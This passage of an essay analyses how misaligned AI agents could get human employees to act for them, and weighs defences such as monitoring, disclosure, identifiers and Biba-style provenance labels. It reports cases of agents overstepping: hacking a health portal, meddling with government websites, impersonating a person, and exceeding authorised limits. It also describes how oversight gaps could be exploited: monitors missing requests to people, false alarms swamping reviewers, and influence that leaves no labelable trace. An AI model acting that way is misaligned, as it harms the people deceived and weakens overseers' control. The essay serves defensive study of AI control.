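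Anthropic had already held back a message of this kind. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* describes an experiment with the safety firm Andon Labs in which an AI called Claudius ran vending machines in Anthropic's offices. After ten days without a sale, Claudius closed the business, then noticed that someone was still charging it a $2 fee. It wrote an email to the FBI's cybercrime division to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". The email was never sent because staff monitored Claudius's outgoing messages, according to BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI*.

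Holding a message has a drawback when the agent is right. If Claudius had discovered a real fraud by Anthropic's own managers, those managers would have had a motive to keep its email from the FBI. To avoid blocking true reports along with false ones, a company could give held messages about its own conduct to a reviewer outside the management chain, such as an ombudsman or an auditor.

### Disclosure and identifiers

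Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required part of the first step. Companies that provide AI systems for direct interaction with people must design them so that people are informed that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Under this rule, someone in the TaskRabbit worker's position should be told without having to ask.

It would help Ana less. The law requires the notice by the first interaction at the latest, so a company that introduced its assistant as an AI in January might have no duty to label each request the assistant makes in July. The ticket also reached her under a human name. A provider can build disclosure into a system, but a misaligned system may write as somebody else anyway, as the agent that posed as a German engineer did in July. Article 50 also doesn't require anyone to hold a dangerous request, so an agent could introduce itself as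 an AI and then ask Ana for the connection.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes a more informative label, an identifier for each running copy of an AI system. Other people could use it to look up details such as who is responsible for that copy and whether it has been involved in incidents. The Philadelphia police could have used one to find out that the tip came from an Anthropic test and whom to call. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) combines identifiers with activity logs and real-time monitoring, which together resemble the system Ana's company needs.

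An identifier helps only if the people who run the agent attach it, or if the services it uses require one. Honest companies would probably comply. But until almost every agent carries an identifier, someone who receives a message without one couldn't tell whether it came from a person or an unregistered agent.

### What the developers say they watch

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's own monitoring. During cyber evaluations, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious) looks for agents that try to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For most other work that its advanced agents do inside the company, Anthropic relies on offline monitoring (reviewing a record of what the agent did). It also automatically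 reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect, which is close to the check that Ana's firewall needs.

These controls mainly monitor what agents do to computers. If an agent asked an engineer to open a connection, it would not have broken out of any containment, and the engineer would appear to be doing his job. Offline review could find the request in the agent's record, but perhaps only after the engineer had complied. Some Anthropic researchers have started to study this gap. They describe simulated cases in which an AI steers a human coworker or coaches a person to act for it, and they hope developers will use such cases to build targeted safeguards.

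After the police tip, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has also built tools that blocked every case in the report in testing. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew about those cases, so the result gives less confidence that the tools would work on a new kind of form.

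OpenAI has made similar admissions. CNA reports that the company apologised in September after one of its agents hacked an Australian health data portal, and Engadget reports that it confirmed agents had meddled with websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. These incidents also concern computers more than people, which may be one reason companies have concentrated on watching networks. Unusual network traffic led AISI to the agent in July, about three days after the agent began its unsanctioned activity.

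Outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts of how well the monitoring works. Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained to Anthropic's chief executive that the company had not released the logs he asked for or answered his question about how often its internal agents had exceeded their authorised limits in the past year. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification, according to Bot Mutiny. Companies have good reasons to keep raw logs private, since the logs can contain customers' data and reveal security flaws. They could still let an auditor read the logs, or publish how many requests they held and how many they should have held.

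### Fifteen hundred false alarms a day

A large AI company would have a lot of requests to watch. Anthropic reported 30,000 agents in September 2026. If each made ten requests a day to people, there would be 300,000 requests a day to check. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless ones would raise about 1,500 false alarms a day. The request rate and the error rate are invented for illustration.

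True alarms are likely to be far rarer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the safety documentation for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that offline monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's responses. If the same share of the 300,000 daily requests were dishonest, there would be about four dishonest requests a week, against 10,500 false alarms. Even if the monitor caught all four, only about one alarm in 2,500 would be true. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm for eight hours a day would see a true one about every 26 working days. This comparison is rough, because most responses are not requests to people and monitors may miss some dishonesty.

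As with the polygraph, most alarms would be false, and reviewers who see false alarms all day may start to dismiss real ones. Something similar happened at Anthropic in spring 2026, when human reviewers dismissed some correct flags from automated monitors as false positives. The monitors had flagged flaws in training environments, the tasks on which Anthropic trains its models.

For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about, and no others as severe. In the illustration, a flag rate of 1.9% would produce about 5,700 alarms a day. Software can do most of this sorting, but then the company relies on one AI to judge another, which may share its faults.

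The company can reduce the load by choosing which requests to review based on their consequences. The table uses two invented figures, five minutes per review and one request in 1,000 for something hard to reverse.

| What people review | Reviews a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every request | 300,000 | 25,000 |
| Every request that wrongly looks suspicious | 1,500 | 125 |
| Every request for something hard to reverse | 300 | 25 |
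| Only hard-to-reverse requests that wrongly look suspicious | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The last option would take far less reviewer time than the others, but it would miss Ana's ticket, which was dangerous but did not look suspicious. Reviewing every request that asks for something hard to reverse would catch the ticket if the reviewer did the job properly, and it would take about three full-time reviewers a day. Five minutes per request would be too short to investigate a supplier but long enough to phone Ana's manager. The other 299,700 requests would still go into the log, where software could search them for patterns and people could look at a random sample.

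### When a colleague passes the request on

The agent might never contact Ana directly. Her manager could ask it to draft a list of jobs for the week, skim the result and send it to her from his own account. If the agent had slipped the new connection into the list, the request would still have originated with the AI, but the email system would correctly record the manager as the sender. He could also ask her in person, leaving no record.

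A company therefore needs to log what an agent writes immediately, before anyone copies or repeats it. Whoever reviews Ana's firewall change could then search the log for the supplier's name and find that it first appeared in the agent's draft. The reviewer could ask the manager whether he had wanted a backup supplier before he read about one.

Finding an AI's words behind a request would not make the request false. If AI systems draft 5% of the genuine tickets at Ana's company and every false one, then learning that an AI drafted a ticket multiplies the odds that it is false by 20. But if they draft 90% of the genuine tickets, the odds go up by only about 11%. As offices use AI for more of their writing, the fact that an AI wrote something becomes less informative. What the agent added without being asked may be more so. (How much a record of a request's origin should affect the trust that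 people place in it is a larger question, which the next section takes up.)

### Whose conversation is it?

Monitoring an agent is less intrusive than vetting its users. Nobody has to look into Ana's debts or friendships to find out that an AI has asked her for a connection. But monitoring an agent's conversations also exposes what people say to it. When METR published the TaskRabbit transcript, it removed the worker's username and the date. Employees would have the same reason to want their privacy protected, particularly if they ask the office assistant about an illness or a difficult boss.

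Ben has the most to lose from the log. His messages over several months would show him coming to believe that the agent suffers, and a security officer could read them, perhaps rightly, as an early warning. But if the company used the log to judge its employees' sympathies, it would turn a check on requests into another form of loyalty vetting. Staff might then move such conversations to private accounts, where the company could see neither their messages nor the agent's.

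The company could avoid much of this by recording the agent's requests by default and opening the employee's replies only when a reviewer needs them to understand a serious request. It could delete routine entries after a fixed period and forbid managers to use them in appraisals. Each limit has a drawback. An agent might prepare for months before making a serious request, and a company that deletes its logs after 30 days would lose the record of the early steps. It could keep the agent's messages for longer than the replies, though the messages can also reveal a good deal about the person who received them.

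Employees also need to know about the monitoring. They may object less if the company explains that it is watching the agent, and they can help by reporting requests that reach them by other routes.

### Does it help to know that an AI is asking?

The evidence is mixed on whether people are more careful when they know a request comes from an AI. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) reports a field experiment in which a financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient human staff, but purchases fell by almost 80% when the chatbots disclosed at the start of the call that they were chatbots.

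Gallegos and colleagues found no such effect in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). About 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Most people believed the label they saw, but the messages changed their opinions about equally whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author.

A customer can end a sales call at once and lose nothing, and a reader of a policy message can consider its argument regardless of who wrote it. But Ana uses the assistant every day, and if it is usually right, learning that it wrote the ticket might reassure her. People who take jobs on RentAHuman also know that the site serves AI clients and apply anyway. A label would probably have made the TaskRabbit worker more cautious, though, since he had already begun to wonder.

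An employer could test this with harmless requests. It could send some staff a request in a manager's name and others the same request with a label showing that an AI wrote it, then count how many complied and how many checked first. A third group could get a label that also includes the manager's phone number and an instruction to call before doing anything. That version seems the most likely to help, because Ana would have a specific step to follow even if she trusted the assistant completely.

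## A proposal to trust an instruction no more than its source

A label showing that an AI wrote a request is of little use unless the company has a rule for handling such requests. One proposed rule is to trust an instruction no more than its source, whoever delivers it. The rule relies on a *provenance label*, a record attached to a message or instruction that shows where it came from. Computer scientists worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1970s and 1980s, while trying to stop untrustworthy programs from doing damage through trustworthy ones.

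Suppose Dan, an engineer with a top secret clearance, asks an AI assistant how to fix a backup that keeps failing. He runs the command it recommends, which fixes the backup but also starts sending a copy of everything to an outside server. Dan knows he is taking an AI's advice, but he is wrong about what the command does, so he is an unwitting helper. The computer accepts the command because Dan has permission to run it, and he has that permission partly because he passed vetting.

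### A program with two masters

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a program that did much the same thing. It was a compiler, which translates code that people write into code a machine can run, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could tell the compiler which file to put debugging information in. The compiler also kept statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

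The operating system let the compiler write to that file because the compiler had permission, without checking whether the user did too. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The compiler had some authority from Tymshare and some from the user, and it had no way to specify which it was using for which file. Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant any harm, but the company would have lost its bills either way.

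Inspecting the compiler would not have revealed a fault. Hardy argued that its code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong only when Tymshare gave it the extra permission. Vetting Dan would not reveal a fault either, because he is an honest engineer with the access his job requires. The danger comes from combining his access with somebody else's instruction.

Tymshare first changed the system so that the compiler could choose which of two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, tokens that each identify a particular file and give the holder permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user who had none for the billing file could not make the compiler write there.

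If Dan's company worked this way, the assistant would have to supply the authority for a change as well as the command. Nobody had authorised the assistant to send data outside the company, so its command would fail even if Dan ran it. But the rule would also block good suggestions for changes that Dan is allowed to make and the assistant isn't, so the company also needs a way for him to adopt a suggestion after someone has checked it.

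### Biba's low-water mark

Hardy's problem is closely related to the older problem of stopping less trusted information from affecting more trusted information. The classic treatment of that problem is Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later worked out the formal relation between the two problems in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

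Military computer security had until then mostly concerned secrecy, or who may read information, while Biba was concerned with integrity, or who may change it. His example was a database of interstate transport routes. Many people can safely read it, but very few should be able to alter it, because the programs that move supplies in a national emergency depend on it.

Biba distinguished direct attacks from indirect ones, comparing them to stabbing someone and secretly poisoning their food. One defence he mentioned against poisoning was to keep people who might do it from getting jobs as cooks or servers. That is vetting, and it works if the cook is the poisoner, but it would not help if an honest cook used flour that somebody else had poisoned, which is roughly Dan's situation.

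In Biba's model, every file and every running program has an integrity level. A file's level depends on how much damage someone could do by altering it. A program's level depends partly on its user's level, which Biba took from the user's security clearance. He reasoned that someone trusted not to reveal information is "not likely to maliciously modify it". That is a fair assumption about malice, but it doesn't cover people like Dan, who meant no harm.

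Biba did not rely on the clearance alone. Under his *low-water-mark* rule, a program that reads less trusted material drops to that material's level:

new level of program = min(old level of program, level of material)

The program can then change only files at or below its new level. Suppose a program reads file A and then writes to file B. After reading A, the program's level is at most A's, so B's level must also be at most A's. If another program reads B and writes to C, C's level is at most B's and therefore at most A's. However many programs pass the information along, it can never reach a file with a higher level than the file it came from.

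This result matters for requests that start with an AI because they can pass through several people. If Dan's manager copies the assistant's command into an email and Dan runs it from there, the command now comes from a respectable sender, but there is no new evidence that it is safe.

Biba described several other rules. The table shows what each would mean if a company applied it to Dan.

| Biba's rule | When a trusted program meets less trusted material | What it would mean for Dan |
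|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | The system forbids the program to read it | He can't consult the assistant |
| Low-water mark | The program reads it and drops to its level | He can consult the assistant but can't change anything important afterwards |
| Ring | The program reads it, keeps its level and must judge the material for itself | He keeps his access and has to spot bad advice himself |
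| Audit | The program keeps its access and the system records possible contamination | He keeps his access, and a record shows that an AI may have influenced his changes |

A company that gives its engineers an assistant and tells them to use their judgement has in effect chosen the ring rule. Biba thought that rule more flexible but less safe, because nothing outside the program stops it from acting on bad material.

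He also acknowledged the low-water mark's "rather disagreeable behavior". A program's level can only fall, so reading something can lock the program out of files it needs, and the only remedy is to restart it. If the same rule applied to engineers, one who read an AI's answers would soon lose all his access, with no equivalent of a restart to restore it.

### Clark and Wilson's approved procedures

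David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published another model in 1987. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they thought security research had served the military's need for secrecy at the expense of the integrity businesses need. The three main parts of their model are well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail.

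A *well-formed transaction* is an approved procedure for changing data that leaves the data valid. A bookkeeper, for example, has to enter a payment rather than type in a new balance, and the procedure takes the same amount from one account as it adds to another. *Separation of duties* means no one person controls every stage. The clerk who prepares a payment can't also issue the cheque, and the person who certifies a procedure can't use it. The audit trail records enough for somebody to reconstruct what happened.

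Biba's levels can't enforce separation of duties by themselves, because two clerks may have the same level and the rule depends on which of them prepared the payment. Clark and Wilson's model also covers how untrusted information can become trusted, which the low-water mark leaves out. An approved procedure examines data from outside and either turns it into valid data or rejects it.

At Dan's company, this would mean nobody could change the backup settings by typing a command directly into the server. Dan would submit the change through a procedure that accepts only approved destinations for the copies. A different person would maintain the list of destinations, and a log would record each request and who made it. The procedure would reject the assistant's command because the outside server isn't on the list, even if Dan's whole team thought the command was fine.

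### The rule applied to one command

The proposal draws on each model. It accounts for Hardy's problem, that an instruction can gain the authority of whoever carries it out. Like Biba's rule, it stops trust from rising as the instruction passes between people. But it lowers trust in the instruction while leaving trust in Dan unchanged, and it lets an independent check raise the instruction's trust level, much as Clark and Wilson's procedures do.

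Suppose the company uses levels from 1 to 3. Dan's clearance and record put him at 3. The assistant is at 1 because nobody has established that its commands are safe. The action gets the lower of the two levels:

level of action = min(level of person, level of instruction) = min(3, 1) = 1

Changing the backup settings requires level 3, so Dan has to wait. If a colleague at level 3 works out from the manufacturer's manual what the command does and approves it, the instruction rises to 3 and so does the action. If the colleague asks the same assistant whether the command is safe, his approval also comes from a source at level 1 and changes nothing. (How to confirm an instruction properly is the same problem that Arup's finance staff faced with a payment.)

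Under this formula, the company still has to vet people. If Carla is at level 1 and carries out a fully confirmed instruction, the action is at level 1, because she might not do what the instruction says. The company also needs separate evidence about the command, since Dan's clearance is evidence only about Dan.

A command's level only determines what the company will let it change before somebody has checked it. Level 1 doesn't mean the command is probably harmful. Most of the assistant's commands may well be correct, and Dan can still read them, learn from them and try them on a test machine.

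The proposal works only if the assistant is given the right level. MITRE's report makes the same point about its own rules, which prevent sabotage only if someone outside the system has assigned the levels properly. A good record on routine questions is weak evidence of how an assistant would behave when it had something to gain, because a misaligned system could also give good advice for a year. A manager might still reasonably want to move the assistant up to 3 after such a year. The company could let the record decide how much the assistant may do on small matters and still require confirmation for anything hard to reverse.

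Researchers in AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, have proposed treating people as untrusted channels, meaning that an AI's suggestion gains no trust when a person passes it on.

### A safety case that left out the staff

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a draft safety case for an imaginary company that makes robots to work alongside people. The company wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' software, and the safety case assumes that the agent may be misaligned. It is meant to show that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm includes any death or a loss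 of more than $10 million.

The team then compared its draft with guidance on human insiders from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, because a scheming AI is somewhat like a disloyal employee. Sabotage was an important risk in both. But the team was surprised to find that it had not considered whether the AI might influence the company's employees. It had also not considered whether the AI might help a malicious employee become more skilled, or help an outsider get into the company's systems.

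The omission is striking because these safety specialists were looking for ways a misaligned AI could do harm. Their draft separates harms that involve human malice from those that don't, and leaves the malicious ones to a separate safety case. A deceived employee like Dan would belong in the group without malice. The team did develop that part, but focused mainly on harmful code. Barrett and colleagues also note that they had not tested their rule for assigning harms with more than one cause. Ben would be hard to place because he knowingly breaks the rules but means well.

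This was an unfinished exercise about a fictional company, so it isn't evidence of how often real safety cases leave people out. But it shows that a careful team can easily leave them out, and that comparing the case with insider-risk guidance was enough to reveal the gap.

The British guidance also helps to explain why unwitting helpers are easy to overlook. In Barrett and colleagues' summary of it, harmful behaviour by an insider requires capability, opportunity and motivation. Carla has all three. Dan has the capability and the opportunity, but only the AI has the motivation. Assessors who looked only at Dan would find no motive, and if they looked only at the AI, they might conclude that it lacked the access to do damage.

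The draft applies a rule very close to the proposed one to documents. Under this rule, the comments, tests and descriptions that the agent writes alongside its code are not evidence of safety until someone has independently established the same facts. The team had not yet gathered any evidence on how well this would work. A company could extend the rule to what the agent tells its staff, although conversations are harder to keep track of than documents.

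### Does the rule insult loyal staff?

Dan has worked for the company for ten years and spent months getting his clearance. He might object to needing a colleague's approval to run one command, and the phrase "untrusted channel" won't reassure him.

The reply is that the label applies to the message, so checking it doesn't accuse the person who passes the message on of wrongdoing. If Dan had written the command himself from the manufacturer's manual, it would not carry the assistant's label. If the chief executive had got the same command from the assistant, it would get the same level of trust as when Dan got it.

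The rule is arguably kinder to Dan than stricter vetting, and it may protect him. If the command turns out to be harmful after a colleague has confirmed it, Dan will have a record that he did what the company asked. Without the rule, he would have to explain on his own why he had sent the company's files to a stranger.

But the reply works only if the company applies the rule to everyone. If managers waive confirmation for people they like, Dan will correctly conclude that asking him for it reflects their opinion of him. The distinction also becomes less clear when he gives the assistant's advice in his own words. A colleague who asks "Did you get that from the assistant?" is asking about the source, but Dan may think the colleague is suggesting he can't think for himself. Staff who dislike the question have a reason to stop mentioning the assistant, which would leave its advice unlabeled.

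### When an AI does most of the work

A more practical objection is that nearly everything in some workplaces would carry the label. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025.

The amount of code has grown too. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but a reviewer still has to read the lines. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800, with Claude writing about 640 of them. Independently confirming those 640 would mean checking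 more than six times as much code as the engineer merged each day in 2024.

Labels also spread, and a label that applies to everything doesn't help anyone decide what to check. If 20% of a company's files contain no AI-written material and a new document draws on three files chosen at random, the chance that all three are free of it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. One version of Biba's rule lowers the level of files as well as programs, and he warned that using it carelessly would eventually bring everything down to the lowest level.

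The best reply is to require confirmation only for consequential acts. Biba's model already allows for this, because a file's level depends on how much damage altering it could do. Most files at a software company are drafts, tests and notes, and changing them would do no serious harm. They can stay at level 1, where people can add an AI's work without asking anyone. The label matters only when that work is about to affect something at level 3, such as the firewall, the payment system or the model's weights.

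Keeping the label on low-stakes work can be useful even if nobody looks at it for months. Suppose Dan plans a firewall change using five notes that the assistant wrote at different times. None of the notes needed checking when the assistant wrote it, but the plan inherits their trust level, so it needs confirmation before Dan carries it out. This works only if the company logs the assistant's messages and someone correctly decides which acts are consequential.

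Independent checks may also become harder to find. When an AI writes most of a company's code, it probably also writes some of the tools that test code. Barrett and colleagues anticipated this and would not count a testing tool as independent if the agent had helped build it. A company that followed their example might find that few of its newer tools qualified. It would then have to maintain some older tools, buy others or pay people to write new ones, and it would have to start before it needed them.

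### Ideas that no label can follow

Suppose instead that Dan asks the assistant about backups several times a week for six months, and it gradually convinces him that sending copies to outside servers is normal practice. He then designs a new backup system from memory and writes every command himself, so there is no message to label. If a colleague asks where the design came from, Dan will truthfully say it is his own.

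Biba's model helps explain why this is difficult. He distinguished external threats, in which one part of a system corrupts another, from internal ones, in which a part is itself faulty or malicious. Access rules can deal with external threats, but he thought internal ones generally required examining the program itself. Advice that Dan reads on a screen is an external influence that a company can label. Once he believes it, it is part of how he thinks, and nobody can examine his beliefs the way a programmer examines code.

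The company could follow the low-water mark, treat Dan himself as contaminated, and lower his access because he has used the assistant. That would bring back the insult and soon apply to the whole staff. It would also be unreasonable, because most of what he has learned from the assistant is probably true. People absorb ideas from textbooks and colleagues too, and no employer labels those. But unlike a textbook, the assistant can tailor its answers to each person and change them for someone who has access to the firewall.

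How much people absorb in this way is uncertain. In the 2026 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on opinions had disappeared five to ten months later among the participants who answered again. But Dan has had more than a hundred conversations, on a subject where he has few firm views and no one to argue the other side. Barrett and colleagues suggest counting the faults found by reviewers who see an agent's explanation of its code and by reviewers who don't. That comparison would measure the immediate effect of one explanation. To measure the slow effect, an employer would have to compare engineers who had used an assistant for months with similar engineers who had not, who may be hard to find.

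The most useful partial answer is to require confirmation for every consequential act, including ones that seem to be a person's own idea. Dan's design would then get the same scrutiny as the assistant's command, and a colleague might ask why the copies have to leave the building. But if the colleague has also spent those six months asking the assistant about backups, outside servers may seem normal to her too. The company could keep a few reviewers who don't use the assistant, though they would fall behind and would still talk to colleagues who do.

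An engineer can also write down his plan before consulting the assistant, so he can see later what the assistant changed. This would work for a question Dan knows is important, but it would not recover what he believed about backups before the first conversation. No one has a full reply to this objection, and it gets stronger as people learn more of their jobs from AI systems.
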